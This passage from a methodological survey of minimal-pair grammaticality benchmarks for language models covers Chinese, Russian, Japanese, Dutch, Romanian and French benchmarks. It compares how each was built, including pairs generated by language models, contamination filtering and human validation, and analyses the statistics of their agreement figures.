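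The resulting vocabulary has 11,988 words, about nine times as many as CLiMP's, and the words are combined in ways that people have used. The list is the weak point, because the script can treat a classifier as an error if it suits a noun but never occurs with it in the treebank. Liu and colleagues add that relying on the treebank limits the sentence structures and makes it hard to add new paradigms. SLING has no paradigms for *ba* or the passive, both central to Chinese grammar.

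RuBLiMP edits whole sentences. Taktasheva and colleagues took Russian sentences of 6 to 50 tokens from Wikipedia, Wikinews and a library of digitized books. A parser, a program that works out which words depend on which, annotated each sentence. Three of the researchers, all native speakers, then wrote rules that find a structure and make it ungrammatical by adding, replacing, swapping or moving something. For example, in *Vpervye kosmonavt spal v nevesomosti* ("For the first time, an astronaut slept in weightlessness"), a rule finds the preposition *v* ("in") and the noun that depends on it, and puts the noun into the wrong case, *nevesomost'yu*, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged.

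The 45 paradigms have 1,000 pairs each and contain about 86,500 different tokens in 24,600 sentence structures. MultiBLiMP similarly uses treebanks to produce agreement pairs in 101 languages.

The typical faults come from the automatic steps. Scanned books contain misread letters, and the parser sometimes gets a structure wrong. An edit meant to make a sentence unacceptable can also leave it acceptable. This is a particular risk in Russian, where word order is flexible and different grammatical cases often look alike. Taktasheva and colleagues therefore narrowed their rules. For instance, the rule that puts verb prefixes in the wrong order applies only to verbs with exactly two prefixes. Linguistics students checked a sample and judged about 94% of the pairs to be valid.

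Some benchmarks use naturally occurring errors from texts by language learners. NoCoLA for Norwegian and DaLAJ for Swedish pair learners' sentences with corrected versions. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues point out that such a benchmark can cover only what learners find difficult, which leaves out much of what interests syntacticians.

### Filtering out familiar sentences

Real sentences create a problem that template sentences mostly avoid. A model may have seen the original during training but will hardly ever have seen the damaged version. It could then choose correctly from memory. Taktasheva and colleagues tried to remove such pairs with a method called Min-K% Prob, which requires no access to the training data. It assumes that a sentence from the training text contains few tokens that surprise the model. The score is the average log-probability of the K% least probable tokens:

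Min-K%(sentence) = average of log P(token | earlier tokens) over the K% of tokens with the lowest values

The five tokens of "The cats annoy Tim" have log-probabilities of −3.0, −8.0, −9.5, −7.0 and −1.5 in the invented example given earlier. RuBLiMP uses K = 60, so the score is the average of the lowest 60% of these values. The three lowest average about −8.2. A sentence that the model had memorized would score closer to zero.

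For each paradigm, Taktasheva and colleagues computed this score for the acceptable sentences under 25 models. They dropped a pair if any model's score was above a threshold, which they chose to leave 1,000 pairs. The threshold therefore depends on how many pairs the benchmark needs, not on a comparison with sentences known to be in the training data or absent from it. Many of the 25 models were also trained on Wikipedia, one of the benchmark's three sources, so some of the remaining sentences were very probably in their training data, and the filter at best ensures that the models have not memorized them well.

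Averaged over the models, accuracy was 6.9 percentage points lower on the filtered pairs than on a random sample from the same pool, and the largest drop was 12 points. This drop does not isolate the benefit that models get from memorized sentences, because the filter can lower accuracy in other ways. Taktasheva and colleagues note that it may favor rare words, which could lower accuracy by themselves, although rare words had little effect in White and Arase's English experiments. The filter also relies on the same 25 models that are tested. It keeps acceptable sentences that contain tokens to which these models assign low probability, but sets no such condition on the unacceptable partners. When the critical word is one of those tokens, the filter favors pairs that the models were likely to get wrong anyway.

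### Examples from journal articles

Linguists have published thousands of judgments on sentences that they built to isolate one point of grammar. Someya and Oseki (2023), in *JBLiMP*, extracted such judgments from articles in theoretical linguistics and turned them into 331 minimal pairs of Japanese. The pairs cover 39 paradigms in 11 phenomena. A well-known contrast from the literature on Japanese shows what this kind of material looks like:

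- Acceptable: *Gakusei-ga san-nin sake-o nonda* ("Three students drank sake")
- Unacceptable: *Gakusei-ga sake-o san-nin nonda* (the same words, with "sake" between "students" and "three")

The literature contains many contrasts like this one, which few people would think of putting into a template. But linguists disagree about the second sentence, and some accept it in a suitable context. A benchmark that copies the asterisk from an article therefore risks relying on the judgment of perhaps one author. For this reason, Someya and Oseki had native speakers check the pairs.

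The other weakness is small size. JBLiMP averages between eight and nine pairs per paradigm, so a single pair moves a paradigm's score by about 12 points. A model that guesses would get at least seven out of eight pairs right about once in 28 attempts, so over 39 paradigms of that size, it would appear to have nearly mastered one or two by chance. The overall score is more reliable, but it doesn't show which rules a model has learned. Published examples may also be in a model's training data, in which case the model has often seen both sentences, with an asterisk marking the ungrammatical one.

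### Hand-written pairs extended by a language model

Suijkerbuijk and colleagues wanted the care of hand-written sentences without being limited to a few hundred of them. For each of BLiMP-NL's 84 paradigms they wrote ten pairs, such as this one about the position of the Dutch verb:

- Acceptable: *Vorig jaar **heeft Roos** veel ruimtes gedecoreerd voor grote bruiloften* ("Last year Roos decorated many rooms for big weddings")
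- Unacceptable: *Vorig jaar **Roos heeft** veel ruimtes gedecoreerd voor grote bruiloften*

They then pasted the pairs into ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), with each sentence marked as correct or incorrect, and asked the model to recognize the pattern and think of 30 more examples. Requests for more than 30 often led to repetition. If the output was still monotonous, they asked for a particular subject or supplied a list of words, such as verbs that take two objects. They repeated this until they had 90 more pairs per paradigm, bringing the total to 8,400.

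A group of eight people checked the output for grammar, spelling, repetition and fit with the paradigm, and corrected it where necessary, though only one person saw most of the pairs. The model did not have to know any rule of Dutch syntax by name, since it only had to continue a pattern. That is also the main weakness. The ten seeds of a paradigm were already similar in length and structure, and the 90 new pairs copied them. (Writing by hand does not prevent mistakes either: nine of the 756 hand-written pairs that went to native speakers turned out to contain spelling errors.)

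Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMP-RO*, used the same approach for Romanian with a much stronger model. They wrote about ten pairs for each of 50 phenomena and kept 493 pairs after checking. They then gave examples to Claude Opus 5.5 and had it write 120 more pairs per phenomenon, or 6,000 in total. Two or three people judged each new pair, and 5,942 remained. One of the phenomena is negative concord. "Nobody came" is *Nimeni nu a venit*, literally "nobody not has come", and the sentence is ungrammatical without *nu*.

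### Are model-written pairs easier for models?

Language models tend to write sentences that similar models rate as probable, so the pairs they generate might be unusually easy for those models. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues compared models' accuracy on their own pairs with accuracy on the generated ones. Every model did slightly better on the generated pairs, by 3.18 percentage points for one LLaMA chat model and by under 2 for all the others. They report that none of the differences came close to statistical significance.

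The gaps are small, but the significance test understates the evidence for them. The comparison involves 840 hand-written and 7,560 generated pairs. If each pair counts as one observation, a gap of 3.18 points gives a z value of at least 1.7 whatever the accuracy, and above 2 if accuracy is 80% or more. The reported values are all below 0.6, so the test must have used far fewer observations. Counting every pair separately overstates the evidence, because pairs in a paradigm resemble each other, but generated pairs may still have a small advantage. The LLaMA model with the largest gap also had extra training on synthetic instructions and chats, as one would expect if experience with machine-written text helped, though a single model is weak evidence.

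The Romanian results look quite different. These are accuracies with SLOR, a score that corrects for length and word frequency:

| Model | Hand-written pairs | Claude-written pairs | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM (multilingual) | 82% | 91% | +9 |
| Salamandra (multilingual) | 82% | 90% | +8 |
| RoGPT2 (Romanian) | 90% | 94% | +4 |
| RoBERT (Romanian) | 92% | 95% | +3 |
| GPT-2, trained on 10 million words | 73% | 72% | −1 |
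| GPT-BERT, trained on 10 million words | 77% | 74% | −3 |
| Word trigrams from 10 million words | 61% | 58% | −3 |

Chance does not explain EuroLLM's nine-point gap, since the 95% interval for its hand-written score runs from 79.6% to 84.9%. But the Claude-written pairs were harder than the hand-written ones for 13 of the 15 small models that Popa and colleagues trained on video captions or on a mixture of children's books, subtitles and speech to children. Of the other two models, one did equally well on both sets and one did better on the Claude-written pairs.

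The two sets differ in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude writes the kind of Romanian that larger models know from the web.

Popa and colleagues kept a Claude-written pair only if its annotators agreed perfectly, but the hand-written set still includes pairs that people disagree on. On the items about object marking and animacy, for example, people chose the intended sentence only 81% of the time. The 58 Claude-written pairs that failed this check cannot have mattered much, because EuroLLM would still score 90% if it had got all of them wrong. The disputed pairs in the hand-written set could account for more of the gap.

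A linguist who writes ten pairs on one topic is also likely to include awkward cases, whereas a language model that continues the list may produce mostly typical ones. This could also explain the contrast with Dutch. A BLiMP-NL paradigm is a single narrow pattern, which leaves little room for easier versions, but a BLiMP-RO phenomenon can be as broad as "object marking across animacy classes". A difference in length between the hand-written and generated sentences could also affect the scores, since the hand-written Romanian sentences have a median of only six words and models generally did better on longer sentences in RuBLiMP.

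The small models might not benefit from clearer cases because their one-million-word training texts contain only 59% to 66% of the distinct words in BLiMP-RO. Their results therefore do not rule out that Claude's pairs are grammatically easier.

Neither benchmark isolated the effect of authorship. That would require linguists and a model to write pairs to the same instructions, and the same judges to check both sets without knowing who wrote each pair. The two Romanian sets rank the 19 models almost identically, so the Claude-written pairs are adequate for comparing models with each other. Using them to compare models with people is riskier, because the human accuracy of 96% comes from the hand-written items. EuroLLM is 14 points behind people on those items, but would appear to be only 5 points behind if its 91% on the Claude-written pairs were compared with the same human figure.

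The table summarizes the eight benchmarks. BLiMP-RO's 50 phenomena are closer in scope to the paradigms of the others.

| Benchmark | Method | Pairs | Coverage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (English) | Templates, annotated vocabulary | 67,000 | 67 paradigms, 12 phenomena | Implausible, uniform sentences |
| CLiMP (Chinese) | Templates, translated vocabulary | 16,000 | 16 paradigms, 9 phenomena | Wrong labels, contrasts in meaning only |
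| ZhoBLiMP (Chinese) | Templates, new vocabulary | 35,000 | 118 paradigms, 15 phenomena | Uniform sentences, unequal length |
| SLING (Chinese) | Treebank phrases in templates | 38,000 | 38 paradigms, 9 phenomena | Gaps in the treebank |
| RuBLiMP (Russian) | Edited corpus sentences | 45,000 | 45 paradigms, 12 phenomena | Parser errors, sentences seen in training |
| JBLiMP (Japanese) | Published judgments | 331 | 39 paradigms, 11 phenomena | Few pairs, disputed judgments |
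| BLiMP-NL (Dutch) | 10 written and 90 generated pairs per paradigm | 8,400 | 84 paradigms, 22 phenomena | Copies of the seed pairs |
| BLiMP-RO (Romanian) | About 10 written and 120 generated pairs per phenomenon | 6,435 | 50 phenomena, 10 domains | Two sets of unequal difficulty |

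## How native speakers judge the pairs

Native speakers may disagree with a benchmark's intended labels, so researchers check the labels in three ways:

- forced choice, in which a judge sees both sentences and picks the better one;
- graded ratings, in which a judge scores one sentence on its own;
- inspection, in which people trained in linguistics decide whether the pair tests what it is meant to test.

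Forced choices and ratings record how speakers react to sentences. Inspecting how a pair is built can reveal faults that speakers' preferences do not.

### Choosing the better sentence

Warstadt and colleagues checked BLiMP with forced choice. They recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and accepted only people in the United States who said they were native English speakers. They tested five pairs from each of the 67 paradigms, and twenty people judged each pair, for a total of 6,700 judgments. Each task included an attention check and a hidden question meant to catch people using bots. Warstadt and colleagues paid $0.25 for five judgments, which they estimated took one to two minutes, so the pay came to between $7.50 and $15 an hour.

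This check is good at finding labels that are plainly wrong. If a template had put its two sentences in the wrong fields, nearly all 20 judges would have picked the supposedly unacceptable one. The majority vote matched the intended label on 96.4% of the pairs they saw, and individual judgments matched it 88.6% of the time. But the judges saw only 0.5% of the benchmark, so they could easily miss occasional bad pairs. If one in ten pairs in a paradigm is faulty, a random sample of five will contain no faulty pairs about 59% of the time.

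Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) had 12 native speakers of Quebec French each judge all 1,761 pairs in their benchmark, *QFrBLiMP*. The pairs come from an online guide to correct French by the Office québécois de la langue française, a public body. The judges were students who answered an advertisement on a university job board. They earned the university's usual hourly wage and needed at most 20 hours each.

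Twelve students at one university are a narrow sample of Quebec's speakers. After 15 practice pairs, they also received feedback and advice on which phenomena to be careful with. Such training can make judges more consistent, but if the feedback followed the benchmark's labels, the students' later agreement with those labels is weaker evidence that other speakers would judge the pairs the same way.

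In a forced-choice task, judges must pick one sentence even when the two are identical. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) reanalyzes the judgments from both benchmarks to test whether language models could replace human judges. It reports that 18 of the 1,711 pairs in the released version of QFrBLiMP consist of identical sentences. If the judges saw those pairs in that form, their answers were meaningless. A "cannot decide" option, like the one White and Arase gave their annotators, avoids this problem.

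An even split is also hard to interpret. One pair in QFrBLiMP contrasts *La majorité des amis de Pierre organisent une fête* ("Most of Pierre's friends are throwing a party") with the same sentence using the singular verb *organise*. The plural verb agrees with "friends" and the singular with "majority". Exactly half of the judges chose each version, and Tang and Qu consider it plausible that both are in use. But the same split could arise if both sentences were bad or if half of the judges spoke a different dialect. Even a unanimous choice shows only that one sentence is better than the other, not that it is acceptable.

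### What the judges are asked

The wording of the question affects what a check measures, and the benchmarks use quite different questions:

| Benchmark | Judges | What they see | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | About 20 crowd workers per pair | Both sentences | Which is more natural |
| QFrBLiMP | The same 12 students for every pair | Both sentences | Which is well written |
| BLiMP-NL | About 30 online participants per pair | One sentence of the pair | How good it sounds, from 1 to 7 |
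| RuBLiMP | 20 linguistics students in all | Both sentences | Whether the pair isolates the intended contrast |

Judges who are asked which sentence sounds more natural can base their choice on meaning and familiarity as well as grammar. One BLiMP pair contrasts the grammatical "James is pleasant to flee from" with the ungrammatical "James is apt to flee from". In the second sentence, "apt" makes James the one who flees, which leaves "from" without an object. Half of the judges chose it anyway. It's odd to call someone pleasant to flee from, and "apt to flee" is an ordinary phrase, so some judges may have judged the wording or the idea instead of the grammar.

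Judges who are asked about good writing draw partly on what they learned at school. QFrBLiMP includes pairs in which the unacceptable sentence lacks *ne*, one half of the French negation, as in *Vous m'aviez dit que je pouvais pas compter sur vous* ("You told me I couldn't count on you"). French speakers often drop *ne* in conversation, but in 93% of these pairs most judges preferred the version with it. This shows that they know the written norm, but it doesn't show that the version without *ne* sounds wrong to them.

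The judges agreed most on verb endings such as *mangé* ("eaten") and *manger* ("to eat"), where on average 96% sided with the majority. The two forms sound the same, so these pairs test spelling, and asking judges how the sentences sound could not have distinguished them. Other pairs replace a French word with an English one, such as *toxicomane* with *addict*. Beauchemin and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs often concern prescriptive style more than basic grammar.

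Neither benchmark's judges answered both questions about the same pairs, so the size of the effect is unknown. But high agreement in QFrBLiMP is partly evidence that educated speakers know the guide's rules, and a speaker can know a rule without finding violations of it unacceptable.

### Rating one sentence at a time

Suijkerbuijk and colleagues collected ratings for BLiMP-NL because a forced choice discards information about how good or bad each sentence is. They ran seven online experiments, each covering 12 paradigms with nine hand-written pairs per paradigm, for a total of 756 pairs. At least 30 people took part in each experiment. Each person rated 108 sentences from 1 ("very bad") to 7 ("very good") and never saw both sentences of a pair. The instructions asked participants to imagine a native speaker they knew well saying the sentence, and to trust their first intuition. TurBLiMP,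 a Turkish benchmark, also has graded ratings.

Each experiment had three versions, with roughly ten people per version. The unacceptable sentence of a pair appeared in one version and the acceptable sentence in the other two, so the unacceptable sentence received about 10 ratings and the acceptable one about 20. After correcting the nine misspelled pairs, Suijkerbuijk and colleagues retested the eight affected paradigms with 30 new participants.

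People use rating scales differently. To correct for this, Suijkerbuijk and colleagues converted each rating to a z-score:

z = (rating − the person's average rating) / standard deviation of the person's ratings

Suppose Anna's ratings average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and Bram's average 4 with a standard deviation of 2. If both give a sentence a 5, Anna's z-score is −2, far below her average, and Bram's is +0.5, slightly above his.

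Dutch speakers rated the unacceptable sentences significantly lower than the acceptable ones in all 22 phenomena. But average ratings varied widely across phenomena, from about 2 to about 6 for unacceptable sentences and from about 4 to about 7 for acceptable ones. Some supposedly unacceptable sentences therefore sounded better to speakers than some supposedly acceptable ones from another phenomenon.

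Ratings differed least for parasitic gaps. One acceptable sentence is *Welke boeken heeft Joris zonder ze echt goed te bekijken opgeborgen?* ("Which books did Joris put away without looking at them properly?"), and its unacceptable counterpart omits *ze* ("them"). The missing object is called a parasitic gap because it depends on another gap, the one "which books" leaves as the object of "put away". English allows this, as in "Which books did Joris put away without looking at properly?" Dutch speakers rated the sentences without *ze* almost as highly as those with it, and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.041, compared with p < 0.001 for every other phenomenon). Suijkerbuijk and colleagues conclude that the construction may not be ungrammatical and advise against testing models on it.

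A forced choice could have hidden this. Suppose that everyone finds both versions good but slightly prefers the one with *ze*, say 6.0 to 5.8. Everyone would pick it, and the label would get 100% support, just as it would if the ratings were 7 and 1. High support can therefore reflect either a large difference or a tiny but consistent one. If judges' preferences follow a bell curve, support depends on the average preference divided by its standard deviation across judges. An average preference of 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives 84% support, and so does an average of 3 points with a standard deviation of 3. A forced choice would have revealed the problem if speakers had no preference, because support would have been near 50%. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues did not run one, so its result for these pairs is unknown.

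### When raters disagree

An average rating can be misleading if it combines two groups of people with opposite opinions. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues looked for this by calculating the intraclass correlation, a measure of how reliably the raters distinguish the sentences. In the version they used, it is roughly

ICC = variance between sentences / (variance between sentences + other variance / number of raters)

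Here "other variance" comes from differences in how strict raters are overall and from disagreements about particular sentences. A value near 1 means that a new group of raters would give similar averages, while a value below 0.5 is usually considered poor. Nine of the 84 paradigms, including all four parasitic-gap paradigms, fell below 0.5 in at least one version of the experiment.

The intraclass correlation can be low even when raters agree as much as usual, because it also falls when the sentences differ little in acceptability. Suppose the other variance is 2, which averaging over ten raters reduces to 0.2. If the variance between sentences is also 2, the correlation is 2 / (2 + 0.2), or about 0.91. If the sentences are nearly equally good and their variance is only 0.1, it drops to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or about 0.33, although the raters are no less consistent. Low values are therefore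 expected for parasitic-gap sentences, whose two versions got similar ratings.

Suijkerbuijk and colleagues then examined the distribution of ratings for these phenomena. The ratings mostly formed one peak, whereas they would have formed two if half of the participants had accepted a construction and half had rejected it. Participants therefore seem to have differed in degree instead of splitting into two groups, although a small dissenting group could still be hidden in such a distribution.

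### Reading times

The same participants also provided reading times. They read each sentence one word at a time, pressing the space bar to replace the current word with the next. The time between two presses counted as the word's reading time. People tend to slow down when something is wrong, so reading times can show where a problem occurs without participants having to give an opinion.

Suijkerbuijk and colleagues compared reading times for the critical region alone and for that region plus the next one or two words, to catch late delays. People generally read the unacceptable sentences more slowly, but the difference was not significant for some phenomena, even though the ratings differed for all of them. An online experiment may be noisier than a laboratory one. People who know they will rate the sentences may also expect errors and be less surprised by them. The absence of a delay in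 this experiment is therefore weak evidence that a label is wrong.

The word-by-word display may also have made bad sentences seem better than they would on a page. Participants could not look back at earlier words, just as listeners can't, and Suijkerbuijk and colleagues cite research in which people rated spoken sentences more favorably than written ones.

### Inspection by people trained in linguistics

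Some faults in a pair make ordinary speakers more likely to agree with its label. If the unacceptable sentence contains a second, accidental error, speakers will reject it even more readily, and the pair will pass a forced choice with high support. Pairs that contrast in meaning instead of grammar, like the Chinese one in which a bicycle throws a man away, will also pass this way. To catch these faults, someone has to check how the two sentences differ.

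Taktasheva and colleagues asked 20 linguistics students from several Russian universities to decide whether RuBLiMP pairs contrast in grammaticality and isolate the intended phenomenon. The students first practiced on ten examples with explanations and had to get more than 70% right. They then judged 50 pairs from each paradigm, for about $20 an hour. In every group of five pairs, the researchers planted one test item whose answer they had already decided. The faulty test items had problems such as several errors at once, changes in more than one place, or a word form with more than one possible reading.

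Taktasheva and colleagues gave more weight to students who appeared more reliable when combining the answers. About 94% of the pairs were valid overall. The share ranged from 92% for government (the rules on which form one word requires another to take) to 100% for reflexives.

These figures depend on how well the students spot faults. They averaged above 75% accuracy on the planted items, where guessing would give about 50%. Combining several answers corrects many individual mistakes, but if the students tend to overlook the same kind of fault, the true share of valid pairs is lower than 94%.

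### How reliable linguists' judgments are

Training in linguistics can also bias people's judgments. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, write that some critics suspect linguists' knowledge of a theory influences what they find acceptable. Others, they note, have suggested that linguists are better than untrained speakers at ignoring irrelevant factors, such as an implausible meaning or a rare word. Juzek and Häussler (2020) list several researchers on each side. The dispute matters to benchmarks because their labels are usually based on examples that a linguist judged informally, perhaps after asking a few colleagues.

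Sprouse and colleagues measured how often such informal judgments hold up in experiments. They randomly selected 150 English sentences marked as unacceptable or doubtful in *Linguistic Inquiry* articles from 2001 to 2010. They matched each with a more acceptable counterpart, usually from the same article, and prepared eight sentence pairs for each contrast. One contrast was a duplicate, which left 149 (148 in the published version).

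The participants were 936 people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk. To check that they were native speakers, they were asked whether they had grown up in the country and whether both parents had spoken English at home. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had no financial reason to lie. A third of the participants did a forced-choice task, a third rated sentences on a 7-point scale, and a third used magnitude estimation, rating each sentence's acceptability as a multiple of a reference sentence's.

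In the forced choice, 141 of the 149 contrasts showed a significant preference in the published direction. One pointed the same way but fell just short of significance, three showed no clear preference, and four were significantly reversed. Sprouse and colleagues' best estimate, based on this task, is that about 95% of the published contrasts hold up, with a margin of error of five to six percentage points. Across all three tasks and several statistical tests, the rate ranged from 85% to 99%. FORRT's online atlas of replication studies lists one successful replication of this work, by Mahowald and colleagues in 2016, who also found that the differences ranged from very large to nonexistent.

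Even at a rate of 95%, a benchmark built from journal examples would contain some contrasts that speakers don't share. If the figure for English also holds for Japanese, this would affect about two of JBLiMP's 39 paradigms. The study covered only ordinary acceptability judgments, which make up about 48% of the English examples in the journal. The rest include judgments about what a sentence can mean or whom a pronoun can refer to.

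A contrast can also be statistically significant even when many people disagree with it. About 100 people judged each contrast in the forced-choice task, and with that many answers, a simple two-sided test is significant once about 61% choose the intended sentence. Agreement between linguists and experiments doesn't prove that both are right either, because, as Sprouse and colleagues point out, the same irrelevant factor could bias both.

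### Choosing between forced choice and ratings

Forced choice resembles the model's task in its result, which is one argument for using it. A judge and a model both end up preferring one sentence, but the model scores each sentence without access to the other, while the judge sees both together and can spot the difference. Someone who would have overlooked the error in "The cats annoys Tim" may notice it immediately beside "The cats annoy Tim". In this respect, ratings of single sentences are closer to what the model does.

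Forced choice saves time over rating only if fewer judges are enough, although Suijkerbuijk and colleagues grant that it is easy and fast. In their own rating study, the median participant took just under 16 minutes to rate 108 sentences, or about nine seconds each. With about 30 ratings per pair, that comes to four and a half minutes of human time per pair. Warstadt and colleagues estimate that BLiMP's 20 choices per pair took between four and eight minutes.

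Forced-choice judgments may be more sensitive than ratings because each person compares the two sentences directly, so differences in how people use a scale don't matter. Sprouse and colleagues tested the same contrasts with both methods, using the same number of participants for each. With statistical models that allow for variation between people and between sentences, they found a significant preference in the published direction for 141 contrasts with forced choice and 129 with the 7-point scale. With simpler tests, the counts were 140 and 138. Forced choice is therefore at least as sensitive as the scale, but the size of its advantage depends on the analysis.

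Ratings show how large the difference between two sentences is and whether both are good or both are bad. Anyone who wants to know whether a model's scores reflect degrees of acceptability therefore needs them, which is why Suijkerbuijk and colleagues recommend them for new benchmarks. A kind of support can also be calculated from ratings. For BLiMP-NL, Tang and Qu calculated the probability that a randomly chosen rating of the acceptable sentence is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the unacceptable one, counting ties as half. By this measure, 38 of the 756 pairs have unsupported labels. However, the ratings come from different people, so this probability is not the share of people who would choose the acceptable sentence if they saw both.

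Ratings from different people are also imprecise for individual pairs. If ratings of the same sentence have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between an average of 20 ratings and an average of 10 has a margin of error of about 1.1 points. Averaged over a paradigm of nine pairs, the margin falls to about 0.4 points if the errors are independent. BLiMP-NL's ratings can therefore reveal a doubtful construction like the parasitic gap, but are much less useful for deciding whether a particular pair is bad.

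## Agreement figures and the rules for keeping items

Benchmark papers usually report human validation with one of two figures. Aggregate agreement is the share of pairs on which the majority of judges agrees with the intended label. Individual agreement is the share of single judgments that match the intended label. For BLiMP, Warstadt and colleagues got 96.4% aggregate agreement and 88.6% individual agreement from the same judgments.

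### Two counts of the same votes

The aggregate and individual agreement figures differ because the aggregate figure uses only the majority's choice for each pair. If 14 of 20 judges choose the intended sentence, the pair counts fully toward aggregate agreement, just as it would if all 20 did. In the individual figure, the other six judgments count as disagreements.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs. On 90 of them, judges choose the intended sentence 93% of the time, and on the other 10 they do so 50% of the time. Then

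individual agreement = 0.90 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.887, or 88.7%

With 20 judges per pair, the majority will almost certainly side with the label on all 90 clear pairs. On the other 10, it will do so about half the time by chance, so

aggregate agreement ≈ 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.95, or 95%

(Twenty judges tie on an evenly split pair about 18% of the time. If ties count against the label, the second figure is closer to 94%.)

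Figures like BLiMP's can therefore come from a benchmark in which one pair in ten has no clear answer, but they don't prove it, because other mixtures give similar figures. If support were 88.7% on every pair, individual agreement would be the same and aggregate agreement would be practically 100%.

Aggregate agreement, unlike individual agreement, also depends on the number of judges. If 70% of all speakers would choose the intended sentence of a pair, most judges on a panel of five will choose the other sentence 16% of the time, while a panel of 20 will fail to produce a majority for the intended sentence only 5% of the time. According to Popa and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used five judges per pair for ZhoBLiMP, so an aggregate figure from those judgments is not directly comparable with BLiMP's.

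Beauchemin and colleagues used a different measure for QFrBLiMP, comparing each judgment with the majority of the 12 judges instead of with the intended label. Average agreement was 86.31%. This measure cannot fall below 50%, however bad the labels are. If 10 of the 12 judges pick the supposedly unacceptable sentence, the pair still scores 83%. Twelve judges who tossed coins would average about 61%, only about 9 points below the lowest result, 69.84%. That result comes from pairs about orphan prepositions, which have no noun after them, as in the well-known Quebec example *la fille que je sors avec* ("the girl I'm going out with").

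Tang and Qu recalculated agreement for QFrBLiMP against the intended labels and got a mean of 86%, so the choice of measure makes little difference overall here. They first had to correct the released files, in which the fields for the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences are swapped, because the mean would otherwise have been 14%.

### BLiMP's four-of-five rule

Warstadt and colleagues kept a paradigm only if most judges agreed with the intended label on at least four of its five sampled pairs. A paradigm could therefore stay even if most judges disagreed with the label on one of those pairs. Two paradigms failed, and the other 67 make up the benchmark.

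How strict the rule is can be calculated. If a share p of the pairs in a paradigm has majority support, and the five pairs are a random sample, the paradigm passes with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

| Pairs in the paradigm with majority support | Chance that the paradigm passes |
|---|---|
| 95% | 98% |
| 90% | 92% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 60% | 34% |
| 50% | 19% |

Raters judged only five of the 1,000 pairs in each paradigm, so a paradigm in which a fifth of the labels lack majority support will usually pass, and one in which half of them do will pass about one time in five. Even five successes out of five are weak evidence about a single paradigm. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the true share of labels with majority support is then 55%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. For four out of five, the bound is 34%.

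The evidence for the benchmark as a whole is much stronger, because only two of 69 candidate paradigms failed. If a majority of raters had supported only 60% of the pairs in 20 of these paradigms, about 13 of the 20 would have failed.

Each of the 67 paradigms scored either 100% or 80% by majority vote, so the published average of 96.4% means that 55 paradigms had majority support on all five pairs and 12 had it on four, for a total of 323 of 335 pairs. If each pair in all 69 candidate paradigms had a 95% chance of majority support, about 53 paradigms would be expected to get five, 14 to get four and two to fail. The actual results are so close to this that the votes hardly show which paradigms are weaker than others. The two rejected paradigms may have failed by chance, if they missed the threshold by one pair.

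The 96.4% figure also excludes the rejected paradigms. Each of these had at least two pairs without majority support, so including them would lower the figure to 95.4% or less.

Individual agreement is more useful for finding weak paradigms, since it rests on about 100 judgments per paradigm instead of five votes. It ranges from 61% to 99%. These are four of the paradigms with the lowest values:

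| Acceptable | Unacceptable | Individual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed. | Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain. | 61% |
| Only those doctors who Karla respects ever conceal many snakes. | Those doctors who only Karla respects ever conceal many snakes. | 72% |
| What could Alan discover he has run around? | What could Alan discover who has run around? | 73% |
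| Julia wasn't fun to talk to. | Julia wasn't unlikely to talk to. | 75% |

The sentence labelled acceptable in the first row is itself flawed because its subject, "many women's touring Spain", would normally take "has". The judges may therefore have been reacting partly to the template.

All four paradigms passed because a bare majority is enough. If 61% of speakers preferred the intended sentence in every pair of a paradigm, a majority of 20 judges would agree with the label on about 78% of the pairs, and the paradigm would pass about 70% of the time. A paradigm could pass with individual agreement as low as 44%, if 11 of 20 judges chose the intended sentence on four pairs and none chose it on the fifth.

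### Removing pairs one at a time

JBLiMP is small enough that Someya and Oseki could use a stricter procedure. They had 15 native speakers judge each of 367 candidate pairs and removed the 36 pairs on which the majority disagreed with the label, leaving 331. There were no ties because the number of judges was odd.

Unlike in BLiMP, every remaining pair has passed a vote, but votes on single pairs are noisy when opinion is divided. With 15 judges, a pair that 60% of speakers would support has a 21% chance of being rejected, and a pair that only 40% would support has the same chance of being kept.

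The removal rate of about 10% is higher than the roughly 5% of published English contrasts that failed in the experiments by Sprouse and colleagues. This doesn't show that Japanese linguists' judgments are worse, because the studies used different methods. Sprouse and colleagues tested each contrast with eight sentence pairs and about 100 people, whereas Someya and Oseki tested individual pairs and wrote some of the acceptable sentences themselves when the articles had no suitable ones.

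Such a filter guarantees 100% aggregate agreement, so that figure no longer measures the quality of the original labels. Individual agreement is still informative, but the filter raises it too. Someya and Oseki report individual agreement of 90.90% and use it as the human baseline. At most seven of the 15 judges chose the intended sentence in each removed pair, so if the 90.90% refers to the 331 remaining pairs, individual agreement on all 367 was at most 86.6%.

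The effect is larger in *JCoLA* (2023), a Japanese corpus of single sentences that judges classified as acceptable or unacceptable. Only its "out-of-domain" part, which comes from different sources than the rest, excludes sentences whose label the majority rejected.

| | In-domain sample | Out-of-domain part |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences judged | 200 | 1,751 |
| Sentences removed | none | 380 |
| Aggregate agreement before removal | 79.5% | 78.3% |
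| Aggregate agreement reported | 79.5% | 100% |
| Individual agreement reported | 75.9% | 85.4% |

The paper does not report the 78.3% figure, which follows from the number of removed sentences. By this measure, the original labels in the two parts were about equally good, and the filter accounts for the whole 20-point gap in reported aggregate agreement.

### Fifty judges or two

Popa and colleagues checked the two halves of BLiMP-RO very differently. For the hand-written half, they recruited 260 native speakers among university students for five experiments. Each person saw every item in one experiment and chose the more natural sentence in each pair. Between 50 and 56 people judged each item, which gives a more precise estimate of agreement than 12 or 20 judges would.

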